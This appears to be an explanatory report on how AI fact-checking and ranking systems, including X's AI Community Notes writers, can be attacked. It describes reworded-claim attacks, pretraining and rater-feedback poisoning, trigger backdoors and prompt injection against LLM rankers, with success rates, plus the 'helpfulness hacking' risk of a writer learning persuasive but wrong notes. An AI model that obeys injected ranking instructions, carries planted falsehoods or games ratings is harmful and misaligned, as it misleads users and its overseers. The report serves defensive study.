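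Besides measuring similarity, Ou and colleagues required the old and new claims to imply each other during rewriting, as judged by a language model trained for that task. For the final count, they only required that the two claims not contradict each other, and people reviewed the rewrites that had failed the stricter test. A rewrite that leaves out a detail doesn't contradict the original, so the final count depends heavily on those reviewers, but the paper does not report how many rewrites they saw or how often they agreed. Without the check during rewriting, nearly half of the changed verdicts came from rewrites that failed the final test.

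Leite and colleagues had a trained annotator judge 690 rewrites against the evidence without seeing the original claims. For the 15 techniques they kept, 90.2% of the rewrites preserved the correct verdict, and most of the others had become impossible to verify. But a claim can stay false and still lose much of its content. In one example, "50 days" became "approximately one and a half months". On average, one or two of the 15 versions of each claim would have failed the check. An oracle attacker always picks the most damaging version and may often have picked one of those, so the oracle results are probably too high.

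None of these studies tested whether readers believed the reworded claims. Vaguer wording can also make a false claim less influential. A post falsely stating that the polls close at 6 p.m. could stop someone from going to vote at 7. If the post said only that voting ends "in the evening", it would be harder to refute but would give that voter little reason to stay home.

### Restating and splitting the claim

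Liu and colleagues found defenses against only 10 of the 38 attacks, all from papers published between 2020 and 2023. Ou and colleagues suggest training models on pairs of original and reworded claims, and checking search queries and sources before the model gives a verdict, but they tested neither idea.

A simpler defense is to restate the claim neutrally before searching. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) traces this to earlier work on turning messy posts into clear claims and making sentences understandable out of context. In the Tarnfield example, a model might turn the sentimental question into "The clock tower in Tarnfield dates from before 1901". Restating the claim removes slogans, double negatives and irrelevant background, but it can't recover a detail the author left out, so it protects less against vague wording. The model could also restate the claim wrongly.

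Magomere and colleagues tested several fixes, including restating the claim, that made models better at matching edited posts to existing fact-checks, by up to 17 percentage points overall and up to 10 on unfamiliar claims. The edits imitated changes that ordinary users make, so a deliberate attacker's edits could be harder to undo.

Splitting a post into separate claims should help when the post mixes true and false facts, provided the system does not let the true claims outweigh the false one. DECEIVE-AFC succeeded less often against HiSS, which already splits claims, than against DEFAME. But it did about equally well against HiSS and LEMMA, and the systems differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that splitting helped.

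### Asking several models, or not answering

If three models each misjudge 20% of reworded claims, their majority vote would be wrong about 10% of the time if their errors were independent, but still 20% of the time if they all misjudged the same claims. DECEIVE-AFC's rewrites worked on three other systems as well as the stand-in, which suggests that errors often overlap. Wei and colleagues list teams of cooperating models among the few defenses aimed at reworded claims, but report no measured effect.

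A system can also give one model several wordings of the same claim and decline to answer if the verdicts differ. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) shows that even GPT-5, a much stronger model and the newest large one in any of these studies, can be inconsistent. The test covered factual questions rather than fact-checking. Among questions from one benchmark that GPT-5 had answered correctly, a single rewording with the same meaning caused an error 9.8% of the time, and the worst of several rewordings caused one 25.3% of the time. When *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) paraphrased its questions, GPT-4.1's average accuracy fell only from 76.3% to 73.7%, but it answered far fewer questions correctly in every wording.

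*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines a model's scores across several paraphrases to estimate how uncertain the model is. In a preliminary test on FEVER claims, the method made Qwen3-8B more robust to changes in wording. The test did not include claims reworded to deceive the model.

The models in the persuasion study had to answer either true or false, so the study can't show how many errors abstaining would prevent. Abstaining would stop Grok from endorsing a false claim. But if an AI note writer abstains on a false post, the post gets no note, just as if the model had judged the post true, so the system would also have to pass uncertain cases to human contributors.

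## Poisoning training data and rater feedback

Poisoning training data changes the model itself. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, in response to the text, and the model uses them for every answer. Deleting the poisoned text afterward does not change the weights. By contrast, a planted web page stops misleading a fact-checking model once the model's operator blocks the site.

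Training poisoning is also harder to trace than poisoning of search results. If a model finds a fake newspaper's page on polling hours through search, the operator can check what the search returned. If the model learned the false 6 p.m. closing time in training, it may repeat the claim without citing a source, and no record links the answer to the documents behind it.

Further training can weaken some planted behavior, but often doesn't remove it completely. DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank Atlantic Council, therefore goes too far in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) when it argues that the only fix is to retrain the model completely.

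### The 250-document result

Developers first train a model on a huge body of mostly public text, a stage called pretraining, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples, such as good answers to questions. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much pretraining text an attacker would have to plant to poison a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

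Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack worked on models of every size tested with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models much harder to poison.

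Fine-tuning attacks also depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

These results do not show that 250 documents could plant a belief about a public event. Ordinary text rarely if ever contains the trigger, so almost nothing in the clean data trains the model to respond to it differently. But a false claim about an election has to compete with every accurate report on it, and a larger dataset will usually contain more of those reports. The model would also have to repeat the false claim in answers to many differently worded questions without a trigger.

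Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behavior would require more documents. They also did not test whether the gibberish attack would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

### Planting opinions and facts

A 2026 study came closer to testing beliefs. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted short texts that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often a model found a statement favoring the attacker's company more likely than the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so slightly more than half the time. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, for the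 largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights:

| Poisoned share of pretraining text | Increase after pretraining | Increase after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The lowest rate works out to about 520,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000. A similar amount of poisoned text made models reliably produce gibberish in one study but only moderately changed a preference in the other, and most of that change disappeared after fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ. A well-documented fact would probably be even harder to overturn than this preference, since there is no settled answer to which aircraft maker is better.

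Fine-tuning removed less of the effect in smaller models. In the smallest, with 65 million weights, 7.4 of the 18.6 points remained at the highest rate. The trend is encouraging, but all of these models are tiny by current standards, so it does not prove that the largest models are safe.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would reach a training dataset. They found comments on 3.4% of web pages in a sample. Software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into saved copies, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality:

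0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. Automated posting makes this feasible. However, the researchers did not post on live websites, where spam protection would stop some comments, and they tested only one public set of filters.

Concentrated training on false posts can teach a model a false story about a real event. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on text that included Facebook posts claiming police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for various offenses and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 for models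 trained on neutral text. But the posts made up 1.76% of the text in an extra round of training, a far higher share than an attacker could expect in a general web crawl.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to poison chatbots is the Pravda network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. It publishes more than three million articles a year in dozens of languages, according to the American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* The Project found the sites so hard for people to use that it suspected their main purpose was to feed automated systems, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming".

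In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based news network 33% of the time. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) attributes this to a deliberate strategy. According to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims, using an innocent, a leading and a malicious prompt for each. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

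Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply published that October in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each prompt four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the site to support a false claim.

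Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Prompts written to match obscure Pravda stories produced 20 of the 34 citations, and NewsGuard's own prompts produced the other 14. The researchers also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and scoring rules, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

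The reply is good evidence that ordinary users would seldom see these claims, but it does not rule out grooming. The researchers expected successful grooming to affect answers to broad questions too. A propaganda network might instead target obscure subjects, where it has little competition, and the researchers accept that people can create data voids deliberately. Both audits also tested chatbots that could search the web. A link to a Pravda page suggests the chatbot found it in a search, so neither audit shows that the network poisoned any training data.

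More recent results depend heavily on which questions the models are asked. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on data voids, subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream media largely did not. Each model repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%. These figures don't measure how often users ask about such subjects.

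The largest measurement is *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a November study from a NATO-accredited research center in Riga. It covers 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave to election questions during Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to openly state-run media and institutions.

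These results weaken both explanations. The covert network had little effect, and the state-linked sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, which are not data voids. The researchers mainly blame how the assistants choose sources in Russian. The answers were generally accurate but rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated.

Some evidence suggests that Pravda articles could enter training data. DFRLab found that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned them, because the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before the network published most of its content.

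Researchers got a language model to reproduce an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word by giving it the first sentence. The 2023 article made false claims about US-Ukrainian biological laboratories, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. A model therefore does not necessarily learn a text because it is in the archive. A model that can reproduce an article from its first sentence also may not repeat the article's claims when asked an ordinary question.

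### Learning from community ratings

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Community Notes have also cited Pravda articles. Some notes used the articles to support pro-Kremlin claims, while others debunked those claims. Raters' reactions to such notes can become training data too.

Before X admitted AI note writers, Li and colleagues proposed a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback. It adapts a common way of training chatbots, in which a small group of paid workers compare pairs of answers. The proposed method would instead use ratings from the whole community:

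1. A separate model, called a reward model, learns from past ratings to predict how different types of raters would judge a new note.
2. The note writer drafts a note, and the reward model predicts each type's ratings.
3. Software uses these predicted ratings to calculate the note's expected helpfulness score, which is high only if people who usually disagree would both find the note helpful.
4. Training adjusts the writer's weights to make high-scoring notes more likely.

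For example, the writer might draft two notes correcting the false closing time. The reward model predicts that 80% of one group and 75% of an opposing group would find a plain note helpful. It predicts 95% and 20% for a note that mocks the poster. The plain note gets the higher expected score, so the writer learns to produce more notes like it. People then rate the new notes, and their ratings can go into the next round of training.

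This loop lets anyone who shifts the ratings also shift future notes. For example, if a group gave high ratings to notes that cite the fake newspaper, the reward model could learn to predict high ratings for that source, and training would then make the writer more likely to cite it. The attack might work even if none of the original notes reached Helpful status, because the reward model learns from individual ratings as well as final outcomes.

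Attackers would probably find it easier to suppress a kind of note than to promote one. To promote it, they would have to make the reward model predict approval from raters with opposing views. They could suppress accurate notes on a subject by making just one group of raters appear hostile to them, because the model that writes notes would then be trained on low scores for such notes.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that earlier attacks on preference data assumed an attacker could alter a stage of training that ordinary web users cannot reach. Poisoning Community Notes ratings requires less access because the ratings come from the public. An attacker needs only contributor accounts whose ratings X uses in training.

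Li and colleagues list "helpfulness hacking" as a risk, but not deliberate poisoning of the feedback. In helpfulness hacking, the writer learns to produce persuasive notes that are wrong. This can happen even with honest ratings if people reward good writing more than accuracy, and poisoned ratings could make it worse.

X trained CN Grok, the Community Writer's custom model, on data about which notes people had found helpful. Miller and colleagues do not give enough detail to tell whether X used the exact method Li and colleagues proposed. X also used Community Notes data to train the Helpfulness Rejector and the small model that chooses among drafts. Poisoned ratings could therefore bias the writer and its filters in the same direction, so the filters might approve notes they should reject.

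No one has publicly documented a case of CN Grok being poisoned, and Miller and colleagues do not report finding or testing for one. This is only weak reassurance, because outsiders cannot inspect the model's training, and a subtle new bias for or against certain sources would be hard to notice.

### Filtering and tracing the data

Removing known propaganda sites before training takes little effort and would catch direct copies of Pravda articles, but it would miss the same claims on other sites. After Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on the Russian social network VK, according to The Decoder. That happened in live search, but a filter that blocks training data by web address has the same weakness.

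Quality filters are not designed to detect false claims. In Graf and colleagues' test, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. This rewriting removed gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies survived. A defense that stopped the 250-document attack could therefore still let false claims through.

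Recording where each piece of data came from, known as its provenance, would let developers treat a page's main text differently from its comments. Graf and colleagues recommend this, along with comparing older and newer copies of a page to find recently added comments, but they tested neither measure. Developers could similarly record which accounts' ratings influenced each round of training. If X later found that 500 accounts had coordinated, it could remove their ratings and retrain the affected models. Li and colleagues recommend verifying that raters are unique people and limiting any one account's influence, which could reduce the damage before anyone detects an attack.

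### Testing the trained model

A broad accuracy test can easily miss a few planted falsehoods, even when its questions are held out from the training data. Tian and Rizoiu found that a model trained on false capital cities scored only 0.31 percentage points lower on a general knowledge test than one trained on the true capitals, a difference that could be due to chance.

Questions about the planted fact work better, but the tester has to know which fact to check and may still look for the wrong detail. In the bushfire study, only seven of the 15 answers that mentioned arson arrests gave the figure of 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

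A model that answers correctly after retraining may not be fully repaired. Tian and Rizoiu retrained models on the true capitals after the models had learned false ones in their place. The models then preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. But when software used their yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cards, it chose correctly only 10.8% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. It chose correctly 88.4% of the time with models that had received the same retraining but had never learned the false capitals. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones.

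A test of a note-writing model should use posts that independent fact-checkers have assessed. If X tested CN Grok by predicting whether raters would approve its notes, poisoned ratings could corrupt the test as well as the training. The test should also include posts that need no correction and record how often the model produces no note, since an attacker may want to suppress notes on a subject.

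### Delaying and auditing feedback

Waiting before training on new ratings gives other raters time to respond and gives X time to find coordinated accounts. X already publishes data on note status with a 48-hour delay, but the Community Writer can see ratings on its own notes in real time. A two-day delay in training would do little against a group that keeps rating for months, and a longer delay would make the writer slower to learn from its mistakes.

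X could also have people check a random sample of notes for accuracy before using the notes' ratings in training. In June 2026 the Community Writer submitted notes on roughly 1,400 posts a day, so a 5% sample would cover about 70 posts a day. The sample should include notes that raters rejected, because an attack meant to suppress accurate corrections would show up there. Random checks could reveal a widespread bias but would probably miss an attack on notes about one county's polling hours, so X would also need to check more notes on subjects where ratings had changed suddenly.

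## Manipulating models that rank posts and pages

If a search tool lists the false post about polls closing at 6 p.m. first and the county's notice eighth, many people will never see the notice. Planted pages, covered earlier, can change what a model recommends. An attack on an LLM ranker instead uses the text of the items being ranked to change their order.

### How an LLM ranker works

Before an LLM ranks anything, software that needs less computing power usually picks a short list, such as the 100 pages that best match the words of a query. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an LLM can be used to order such a list. In pointwise ranking, the model scores each item by itself. In pairwise ranking, it reads two items and picks the more relevant one, and software combines the results of many comparisons (ten posts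 make 45 pairs). In setwise ranking, the model picks the best item from a small set, and software repeats this until it has the top results. In listwise ranking, the model reads the whole list and writes out a new order.

In the last three forms, the prompt contains the operator's instructions and several competing items, so any item can carry a prompt injection about how to judge them.

In an early demonstration, *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024), Kumar and Lakkaraju used software to search for strings of text that raised a product's rank when added to its description. Some of these strings were unreadable to a person.

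### Injected instructions

Yin and colleagues tested two attacks written in plain language, which Qian and colleagues devised in 2025. Objective hijacking tells the model to name the document containing the attack text as the most relevant. Criteria hijacking redefines relevance so that this document fits best.

The researchers first had each model rank passages from a web search collection. They then added the attack to a passage that the model had not chosen, and counted a success if the model now put that passage first. The table gives success rates with the text at the end of the passage, from roughly 4,000 trials each:

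| Model | Pairwise, objective | Pairwise, criteria | Setwise, objective | Setwise, criteria | Listwise, criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 8% | 87% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 95% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99% | 71% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4% | 3% | 6% | 5% | No valid answers |

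Objective hijacking was weaker in the listwise form, with success rates between 22% and 93% for the first five models. The researchers had to correct the attack's wording for that form, so those results are not directly comparable with the other results.

Larger models were generally easier to manipulate. In the pairwise form, objective hijacking worked 16% of the time on the smallest Gemma 3 model and 99% of the time on the largest. The trend was less regular in the Qwen3 family, where the attack worked almost every time on the smallest model. Larger models are probably easier to manipulate because they follow instructions better, including instructions they should ignore.

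Short texts were also more vulnerable. The attacks worked best on a collection whose texts averaged 50 words, possibly because the injected text made up a larger share of each document. An ordinary X post of 280 characters holds about 50 words.

A second test measured damage to a complete search system. Software picked 100 passages for each query, and each model then ranked them by choosing from sets of four. The researchers scored the rankings with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the most relevant documents are at the top of the first ten. Across 15 models, the attack lowered the average score from 0.658 to 0.295. Simple word-matching software scored 0.506 by itself, so most of the models under attack made the results worse than using no model at all.

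That average understates the harm to the vulnerable models because it includes two Flan-T5 models, whose scores did not fall, and a tiny Gemma model that was bad at ranking even without an attack. For the other 12 models, the average fell by about two-thirds, from 0.691 to 0.235.

However, the attack in this second test altered every irrelevant passage, which Yin and colleagues acknowledge an outsider could rarely do. A seller might control one page in the list, which is closer to the first test, where the attack altered one passage among two or four.

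The models are also old. Hidden instructions almost never worked on the newer models that Chen and colleagues tested. Their study used a different task and different injected text, so the gap does not measure progress exactly. But it suggests that the link between size and vulnerability may not hold for models trained to ignore instructions in documents.

People have tried this kind of attack outside the laboratory. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review. The instructions, in white text or tiny type, told any AI reviewer to give only a positive review. The papers' authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. One of them defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who let a chatbot do their work. The discovery does not show that any paper got a better review.

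### What a rise to first place is worth

Suppose ten posts appear in a search for a county's polling hours, and the search produces 100,000 views in total. Assume that the first post gets 30% of the views and the others get 18%, 13%, 10%, 8%, 6%, 5%, 4%, 3% and 3%. The false post starts in eighth place. Its author adds text that moves it to first, and seven posts each drop one place:

| Post | Rank before | Views before | Rank after | Views after |
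|---|---|---|---|---|
| County's notice (8 p.m.) | 1 | 30,000 | 2 | 18,000 |
| Local news report (8 p.m.) | 2 | 18,000 | 3 | 13,000 |
| False post (6 p.m.) | 8 | 4,000 | 1 | 30,000 |

The false post gets 7.5 times as many views as before. Nearly half of the 26,000 views it gains come from the county's notice.

A false post that wins most single comparisons can still miss first place. If the ranker works in pairs, the post has to beat nine others. If it had a 95% chance of winning each comparison and the results were independent, it would win all nine 63% of the time. With one loss, it would usually still rank near the top.

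### Text that looks natural

A sentence ordering the model to rank a product first is easy for a person to spot. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a less obvious attack, Rank Anything First (RAF), which adds a short passage to a product's description. The passage raises the product's rank but still reads like ordinary advertising.

RAF builds the passage one token at a time. For each position, it estimates which tokens would make the model more likely to name the product first and which would sound natural after the preceding words. It shortlists 512 candidates, calculates both effects exactly for each, and picks one partly at random, favoring those with the best combined score. The balance between the two goals changes from one token to the next:

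readability weight = 2 × (maximum uncertainty − current uncertainty) ÷ maximum uncertainty

When the preceding words strongly suggest the next one, the model's uncertainty is low and RAF gives readability more weight. When many words would fit, RAF can choose more freely among them to improve the rank. The calculation requires access to a model's weights, so an attacker has to tune the text on an open model.

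The researchers tested 30-token passages on four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each model ranked books, cameras or coffee machines, and the researchers shuffled the products before every run. An unaltered product should have an average rank of about 5.5. Perplexity, the measure of how unlikely a text's wording is, covers the whole altered description:

| Attack | Average rank across 12 tests | Perplexity |
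|---|---|---|
| Rank Anything First | 2.4 to 5.3 | 11 to 29 |
| StealthRank, another 2025 attack | 4.3 to 7.3 | 40 to 96 |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's method | 5.6 to 6.9 | 26 to 240 |

Kumar and Lakkaraju's method did no better than leaving the product description unchanged once the products were listed in random order. Earlier tests had always listed the target product last.

Aiming for readable text made the attack more effective on one model that Xing and colleagues tested. When they removed the readability goal, the average rank worsened from 3.7 to 5.0 and perplexity rose from 14 to 75. Without that goal, the search for each token converged poorly.

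RAF's failures showed the conflict between effect and stealth. Some passages, such as a list of uses for a camera, read so smoothly that they had no effect. In others, RAF reused the same effective phrases, so an espresso machine and a cappuccino maker could both get "stainless steel body". Each description looks normal alone, but software that compares listings could find the repetition.

RAF may not work at all on stronger models. Text tuned on Llama 3.1 8B gave cameras an average rank of 3.4 on that model and between 3.3 and 3.9 on three other small models. On GPT-5.1 the average was 5.8, slightly worse than the 5.5 expected with no attack, though Xing and colleagues call this a partial effect.

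### What ranks posts on X

X's main feed, called For You, uses a Grok-based model in a very different way. X (2026) describes a system that collects recent posts from accounts a person follows, adds posts from strangers that match the person's past behavior, and predicts how that person will react to each one. The predictions cover likes, replies, reposts, shares, time spent on the post, blocks, reports and several other actions. A simple formula turns them into a score:

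score = sum of (weight of each action × predicted chance of that action)

Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. The system then lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of strangers' posts and filters out spam.

The predicting model is based on the architecture of Grok-1, an older language model that xAI released openly. *Phoenix*, X's documentation for the model, lists its inputs as numerical codes for the user, the posts, their authors and the user's earlier actions. The list does not include the text of the posts, so the model does not read them as a chatbot would. It also scores each post without access to the other candidates.

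The attacks on text rankers don't carry over to X's published model. A sentence in a post telling the model to rank the post first would have no direct effect, because the model never receives that sentence. X describes the code as representative of its internal model, except for changes that help it run at scale. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, a blog post by Clayton Bax, points out that X released only a small version of the trained model, so outsiders can't check why a particular post ranked where it did.

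### Signals an attacker can supply

An attacker has to influence the predicted reactions instead. X began publishing the weights in August 2026. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's unofficial reading of the code, made with the help of Anthropic's Claude, lists recent values. A like has a weight of 0.708, while a reply between people who follow each other and a copied link each have a weight of 20. A click on "not interested" has a weight of −55.72, and a report has a weight of −234. At those values, a 0.2% chance of "not interested" (−0.11 points) outweighs a 10% chance of a like (+0.07).

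Fake accounts can supply some of these reactions. According to Mick, a post's first like and its 32nd each give it another way to reach people who don't follow the author, and early likes help decide which new posts from smaller accounts X shows to strangers. An attacker with 32 accounts could get the post with the false closing time past both thresholds. X also trains the production model continuously on live behavior, so fake likes might raise the model's predictions for that post, and mass reports might lower its predictions for the county's notice. But the predictions are specific to each viewer, so the model might mainly learn what the fake accounts respond to.

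Attackers could also use real people's anger to influence ranking. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which X's feed treated outrage as interest. When users replied to posts that made them angry, the feed showed them more such posts, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. An attacker could therefore word the false closing time as an insult to one party's voters, so that people who argue with the post help spread it. Musk has since announced that X will better predict how long people will spend on a post, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that a provocative claim can hold attention as well as a useful explanation can.

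X has started to counter the crudest tactics by labeling posts that push people to reply, share or click. Its code includes a rule that does not count predicted replies for posts labeled as reply bait, but Mick could not confirm that the final switch for this rule is on.

### Where language models do read posts

X uses other models to judge the text of replies. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* examines X's code from August 2026, in which a small Grok model scores some replies from 0 to 3 in threads that involve an account with more than 15,000 followers. A score of zero lowers the reply's rank and normally adds a label that limits its reach. Because the model reads each reply's text and scores it separately (pointwise ranking), a reply could contain an instruction aimed at the model, though no public test shows whether that would work.

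A separate check looks for coordinated spam in threads. A language model flags suspicious replies, and ordinary code then applies fixed rules. The code drops the finding unless the model flagged at least two posts, including the newest reply. It also drops the finding if the person who started the thread had already answered the newest reply's author. An injected instruction would have to get past these rules as well as the model.

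But fixed rules also leave gaps that attackers can use. The check skips threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, so a group could post the false hours under a small local account's posts without triggering it. X left the models' main prompts out of the release "to reduce gameability of the system". It also withheld the Grok systems that predict rule violations, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. This secrecy makes attacks harder to design, but it also prevents outsiders from testing the models for injection.

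The feed code may also use judgments about a post's text. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, Aras found that another Grok-related service gives posts a quality score and a "slop" score. The public code does not show how these scores affect the feed.

Facebook has moved closer to ranking by text. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) explains that users can now describe what they want to see in their own words, and that language models combine these descriptions with users' past behavior. If the same model reads a user's request and the text of posts, someone could write a post that the model mistakes for part of the request. Meta does not describe the system in enough detail to tell whether that is possible.

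A developer could also tune trial notes to score well on the small model X uses to admit new AI note writers, but human ratings would still decide which later notes reach the public.

### Separating content from instructions

An operator can put markers around each item and tell the model to treat everything between them as material to judge. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Xing and colleagues tested this. Because the markers are text, they help only if the model has learned to treat them as boundaries, and an attacker may try to imitate them.

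Separation has a more basic limit against attacks like RAF, which need no instruction. RAF selects words for their fluency and their effect on rank, without checking whether the result is true. One successful RAF passage credited a book with a Pulitzer Prize. A model could correctly treat that passage as part of the description and still rank the book higher because of the prize, and it would have to check the claim to avoid this.

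### Filters

A perplexity filter works well against clumsy attacks. In the tests by Xing and colleagues, a cutoff of 40 would have flagged all 12 averages for StealthRank and 11 of the 12 for Kumar and Lakkaraju's method, but none for RAF. The researchers did not report scores for unaltered descriptions, so it is unknown how many honest sellers such a filter would flag.

Checking for suspicious words, such as "top" and "recommend", works no better. RAF's passages contained these words about as often as the older attacks did, and honest advertising uses them too. Comparing listings for repeated phrases looks more promising against RAF, but an attacker who promotes only one product would leave no repeated phrases to find.

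Hidden text is easier to handle than visible instructions. Software can compare what a page displays with what its code contains and remove any text that isn't displayed before the model reads it. That would catch white text in a research paper but not an instruction readers can see. On X, where readers can see most of what a post contains, a visible instruction would also make the post look suspicious.

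### Shuffling and repeated judging

Shuffling the items removes any advantage that comes from their order. This probably explains part of why Kumar and Lakkaraju's method did poorly when Xing and colleagues retested it. But RAF still worked on small models under the same shuffling, and the plain instructions that Yin and colleagues tested worked whichever passage in a pair came first.

Judging the same content several times and taking the majority helps against occasional errors but can make a reliable attack stronger. If an injected text wins 95% of single judgments, it wins 99% of majority votes over three independent judgments. Using different models would help only if some of them resisted the text.

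For 14 of the 15 models, injected text did more damage at the end of a passage than at the start. An operator could repeat the ranking instructions after the items so that an attacker's text never comes last, but the researchers did not test this.

### Resistant models and other signals

The Flan-T5 models resisted both attacks, which had an average success rate of about 3%. In their encoder-decoder design, one part of the model processes the whole prompt in both directions before another part writes the answer. Most current language models process text only from left to right. Yin and colleagues suggest that the encoder-decoder design makes a model less sensitive to an instruction near the end of the prompt.

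The larger Flan-T5 model scored 0.695 for ranking quality without an attack, compared with 0.746 for the best model in the study. Under attack, it scored at least 0.691, while no model outside its family scored above 0.517. An operator who chose it would give up some quality for a large gain in security. But Flan-T5 is the only encoder-decoder family in the study, so something about its training, rather than that design, could explain the result. It also failed to produce usable lists in the listwise form. The researchers used the same two attacks on every model, while a real attacker could tune the text to Flan-T5.

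Pointwise scoring would stop an injected text from affecting how the model judges rival items, although the text could still raise its own item's score. Yin and colleagues did not test pointwise scoring.

An operator can also combine the model's judgment with signals that don't come from the text. Suppose a ranker averages a text score and a score for the author's record, each from 0 to 1. The county's notice scores 0.9 on both, so its average is 0.9. Injected text raises the false post's text score from 0.3 to 1.0, but its author's record is only 0.2, so its average rises from 0.25 to 0.6 and it stays below the notice. If the attacker buys an established account with a record of 0.9, the average becomes 0.95 and the false post ranks first. This defense therefore depends on how hard it is to build a good record and how much it costs to buy one.

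## How cross-rater scoring decides which notes are shown

An attacker with enough accounts can win any vote that counts every account equally. Community Notes began with such a vote. It showed a note if at least 84% of raters found it helpful, so the larger side in a political argument could get its own notes shown and keep the other side's hidden. Twitter replaced this rule with cross-rater scoring on February 28, 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026).

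In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Keith Coleman describes COVID as a good test of the program. His team wanted notes that people who normally disagree would find helpful.

### The scoring formula

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by Twitter staff that uses the program's original name, set out the method. Software turns each rating into a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then looks for the values that best predict all the ratings with this formula:

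predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- **μ** is the general tendency of all raters to find notes helpful.
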